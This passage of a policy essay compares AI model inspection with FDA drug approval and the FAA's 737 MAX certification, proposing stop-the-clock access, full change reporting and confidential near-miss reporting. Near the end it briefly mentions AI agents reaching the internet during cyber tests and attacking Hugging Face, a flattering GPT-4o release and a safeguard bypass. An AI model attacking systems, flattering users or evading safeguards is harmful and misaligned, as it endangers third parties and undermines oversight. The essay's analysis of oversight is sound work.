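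Far more drugs drop out during trials than at the final decision. By the FDA's rough figures, about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25% to 30% from phase 3. Together, these rates imply that only 6% or 7% get through all three. Companies give up on the others for reasons including weak results, side effects and cost.

Rare side effects can get past drug approval. Suppose a drug destroys the liver of 1 in 10,000 patients. If 3,000 people take it in trials, the chance of seeing even one case is 26%, and doctors might blame that case on something else. If 2 million people take it after approval, there will be about 200 cases.

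The FDA therefore also relies on studies after approval, and it now sometimes accepts less evidence beforehand. RAPS, an association for people who work in medical regulation, reports that 81% of new drugs approved from 1995 to 1997 had at least two main trials supporting them, compared with 53% from 2015 to 2017.

### Thalidomide: a catch without a finding

Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and later in dozens of other countries. In September 1960, the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency.

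Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found the safety data inadequate and asked for more, which restarted the 60-day period. She kept doing this for over a year. In early 1961 she read a British report of nerve damage in people who had taken thalidomide for a long time. She then asked the company to show that the drug was safe during pregnancy.

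In November 1961, a West German doctor linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The manufacturer soon withdrew the drug there, and Richardson-Merrell dropped its American application in March 1962. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, including 17 in the United States by the usual count. The American cases occurred partly because Richardson-Merrell had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors for what it called trials.

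Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market without knowing that it caused birth defects. She could do this because the company had to show that the drug was safe, and it had not. By contrast, if American AI inspectors are still uncertain when their 30 days of access end, the developer can release the model.

Her delay also worked because evidence was accumulating abroad. If every country had waited as long without testing for birth defects, nobody would have learned of the danger.

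In 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which made companies prove their drugs worked and ended the rule that drugs were approved automatically after 60 days. In Senate testimony, Ramachandran (2025) credits the FDA with then setting specific standards for the studies companies must carry out before approval.

### Vioxx: a common illness that hid the harm

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, after about 5,000 patients had taken it in trials without a clear sign of heart trouble. In a 2000 trial of about 8,000 patients, 0.4% of those on Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller.

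Merck attributed the result to naproxen protecting the heart rather than Vioxx harming it. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show which explanation was right. From April 2002, the drug's label included the result, and sales continued. In September 2004, a trial with a placebo group showed about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients on Vioxx, and Merck withdrew the drug.

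By then about 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They extrapolated from the patients of one Californian health care organisation, so the total is uncertain. Their estimate would mean one extra case for every 140 to 230 people who took the drug.

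A large trial can detect a side effect that common, but it was hard for doctors to notice in ordinary practice because older people often have heart attacks anyway. A doctor with 100 patients on Vioxx would have seen fewer than one extra case on average, with nothing to connect it to the drug. By contrast, the injuries thalidomide caused were otherwise so rare that a cluster of cases stood out.

Some harm from AI would be similarly hard to notice. An outbreak of an unknown virus would prompt an investigation at once, but if a model helped criminals break into 10% more companies, each break-in would look like any other. A government could detect the increase only with reliable counts of break-ins before and after the model's release, and even then the increase might have another cause.

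### A third of new drugs get a safety warning

Few drugs do as much damage as Vioxx, but new safety warnings are common. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. The agency took at least one safety action on 71 of them (32%). The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

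The 123 actions included 61 boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and 59 safety communications to doctors and the public. Only three drugs (1.4%) left the market for safety reasons. For most of the others, doctors got better information about a drug that was still worth using. Ross, who co-wrote the study, told The Hospitalist that the safety communications were a sign that the FDA was following new drugs well. The count may be too low, because the agency can act only on problems that someone notices.

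Studies that count every new warning find many more problems. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved early between 2011 and 2020 (69%) later had a safety action, but only two left the market for safety reasons. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* reports the same percentage for rare-disease drugs approved from 1999 to 2018. Only 14.5% of those drugs had a boxed warning or a suspension. The one suspended drug, a cancer medicine that could cause dangerous blood clots, returned after two months because its benefits outweighed the risk for the few patients who needed it.

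The FDA may have become quicker to act since a 2007 law gave it more power to demand studies after approval. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* compares drugs approved before and after the law. Among drugs with a safety action within five years, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. Better monitoring or riskier drugs could explain the drop. The comparison also leaves out drugs whose first action took more than five years, so it doesn't show that the FDA became quicker overall.

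### Approvals just before a deadline

In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, studied the effects with two colleagues in 2008. According to the Harvard Gazette, approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons as drugs approved after the deadline. FDA staff disputed some of the data, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

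Downing and colleagues found a similar pattern. Drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events of other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). These drugs made up 23.6% of the total (Healio, 2017).

Rushed reviewers may make more mistakes, but reviewers may also take longest over the drugs that are hardest to judge. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports that drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer safety events. If speed alone caused safety events, those drugs should have had the most. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* finds that drugs with reviews of more than 400 days had safety actions sooner, which suggests that a long review often means the drug was hard to judge. But difficulty does not easily explain why drugs approved just before a deadline did worse than those approved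 just after it, so haste probably has some effect.

AI inspectors with 30 days have about a tenth of the 311 days that the FDA spent on the median drug in Downing's study. They will often face the same choice as the FDA between approving a model they are unsure about and missing the deadline. An access agreement could let them stop the clock when a developer's information is incomplete, as Kelsey did with thalidomide. To keep inspectors from delaying a launch without good reason, the agreement could require them to state in writing what was missing.

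### The patients who wait

A regulator can also cause deaths by keeping a good drug from patients. If a drug would prevent 5,000 deaths a year and its review takes six months longer than necessary, about 2,500 people die who could have lived. Officials may become too cautious because these people's families usually don't learn that the drug existed, but the victims of a bad drug can sue and testify before Congress.

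Drug reviews got faster after the 1992 law on fees. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians of how drugs are approved, reports that the median time to approval fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the law. The share of new drugs that became available in the United States before any other country rose from 2% or 3% in the 1980s to 60% in 1998.

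In 2008, the economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated that faster reviews were worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies, or 140,000 to 310,000 years of life at $100,000 per year. Their upper estimate of the harm from drugs that later left the market was 56,000 years of life.

On these figures, faster approval did at least two and a half times as much good as harm. But the benefit figure comes from economic estimates, not a count of patients who lived longer. The harm figure covers only drugs that companies withdrew, though most drugs with serious side effects stay on sale.

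Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease before the evidence is complete, based on early signs such as a shrinking tumour. The company must confirm the benefit later. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* reports a median of 3.2 years between accelerated and full approval. Companies never confirm the benefit of a few of these drugs, which the paper describes as an expected trade-off for getting the others to patients sooner.

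This is easier to defend in medicine than in AI, because the patient who takes the risk may also benefit. Someone with an incurable cancer can reasonably choose an unproven drug. When a company releases a model that helps its customers but could also help attackers, many of the people who could be harmed are not customers and have not accepted the risk.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX got its certificate

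Aircraft regulators depend heavily on manufacturers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf whether a design meets the rules. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, while the Boeing unit that did most of the certification work had 1,500.

Much of what is known about the 737 MAX comes from House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after they obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records. It describes how the main fault got through:

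1. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two.
2. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the test.
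3. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan.
4. In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. It had already analysed what would happen if the system failed, and it didn't repeat the analysis. Hours after approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the change.
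5. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

The FAA's flight test staff knew that MCAS had become stronger, but key certification engineers did not, according to a government report quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS push down the nose of a Lion Air jet more than 20 times before the jet crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines jet, killing all 157 on board.

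The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had nevertheless followed the established process. But the process had a gap because the FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes from earlier models were significant, and Boeing did not list MCAS among them. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but two remain open, including one to update the rule on new technology in existing models.

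AI inspectors have a similar problem when they rely on a developer to tell them what has changed since the last version. The developer could honestly regard a new tool or a looser filter as minor. An access agreement could require the developer to report every change to the model and its safeguards once an inspection has begun, and let the inspectors decide which changes need another test.

It is hard to act for a regulator while working for the company it regulates. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who represented the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Evaluators who work inside an AI company have more freedom if someone else employs them.

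### Fifteen more crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had a second chance to catch the problem. Within eight days it sent pilots an emergency directive on how to respond to such a failure. In December 2018 its engineers estimated that if Boeing didn't fix MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life, with over 2,900 deaths. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. By the time of the second crash, Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more, bringing the fleet to 387.

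The FAA's decision was easier to defend than the estimate of 15 crashes suggests, because the estimate covered 30 years and the agency planned to wait about seven months. The estimate assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If all of them flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft flying for seven months add up to some 200 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash before the fix would have been roughly 2%. It would have been higher if the FAA's estimate allowed for years in which the fleet was still growing.

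Even this lower figure depends on the FAA's assumption that only 1 in 100 pilots would react wrongly when MCAS failed. If 1 in 10 did, the chance of a crash before the fix would have been about 20%. The FAA had reason to doubt its assumption because one crew had already failed to save its aircraft, and Boeing's simulator test would have given it another. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the committee's staff that what the agency had learned about MCAS had not seriously concerned him, because the design relied on pilots to intervene.

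The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. A second regulator can shorten such a delay if it has its own information and power to act. This is a reason for Britain to keep testing American AI models, although its institute lacks the power to act.

### Why flying became safer anyway

Flying is far safer than it was 50 years ago, despite these crashes. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell by a factor of about 39, from 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The later period includes both 737 MAX crashes.

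Certification deserves only part of the credit for safer flying, and nobody can say how much. Engines also became more reliable, pilots began to train in better simulators, and aircraft got instruments that warn of high ground and other traffic. Many of these improvements came from studying crashes. Under international rules, accident investigators look for causes to prevent future crashes, not to assign blame. In the United States they work for the National Transportation Safety Board, which can only make recommendations but is independent of the FAA and can criticise it openly.

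The transport secretary ordered an outside audit of the 737 MAX's certification nine days after the second crash, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

Airlines also learn from accidents that almost happen. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines.

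Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. People may trust the system more because NASA doesn't regulate them.

An incomplete report contributed to the Lion Air crash. MCAS had failed on the same aircraft the day before, but an extra pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the system that was moving the tail, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention this step, so the next crew had no record of it.

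AI developers have near misses too, such as the warning signs at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. If staff at every developer could report such events confidentially to a neutral office, a warning from one company might reach the others before anyone got hurt. This would supplement laws requiring companies to report serious incidents, because an engineer may notice something strange before managers recognise it as serious.

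### How well does the comparison fit AI?

Supporters of an approval system for AI accept that governments are not ready for one. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for considering such a system for frontier models, but lists three urgent steps and four more that need serious work before a government applies one. It also notes that the FDA, the FAA's counterpart in medicine, had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI.

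Those devices are easier to judge because each has a narrow purpose. If software looks for tumours in X-rays, doctors can compare its answers with later biopsies. In drug trials, the company and the regulator likewise agree beforehand on an endpoint, an outcome such as survival after five years. Frontier models have thousands of uses, and there is no agreement on which test result would show that one is safe enough to release.

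An AI model is also less stable than a drug. A pill sold in 2004 contained the same substance as the pill in the trials, while a developer may change a model's filters every few weeks. Patients also don't normally try to make a medicine dangerous, as attackers do with a model, so drug trials predict ordinary use better than AI tests predict misuse.

In other ways AI is easier to test. Inspectors can run a copy of a model a million times without putting a patient at risk, then test a fix the same day. A trial that takes years in medicine may take hours with AI, if the danger shows up in software and not only in a laboratory or on the street.

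A developer can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers faster than a company can recall pills. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to replace its flattering version of GPT-4o. But in the worst cases in medicine and aviation, deciding to withdraw a product took much longer than withdrawing it. Merck could have stopped selling Vioxx at any time, but did so four years after the first worrying trial. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX with a single order, but waited four and a half months after the first crash. OpenAI could also have ended its cyber tests at any time, but the attack on Hugging Face came at least five weeks after agents were first seen on the internet.

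Open-weight models are harder to withdraw than pills or aircraft, because patients eventually use up their pills and a grounded aircraft can't carry passengers. Switching off any model also doesn't remove instructions that users have already saved.

A government could still copy the FDA's practice of approving a drug for particular uses rather than as safe in general. An AI regulator could approve a model's safeguards against biological misuse if a skilled team failed to find a universal bypass in, say, 500 hours. At least some of the systems that the British institute had examined by December 2025 would have failed this test. Claude Fable 5 might have passed a similar test for hacking, but that test would not have counted the narrow bypass that led the Commerce Department to act against the model.
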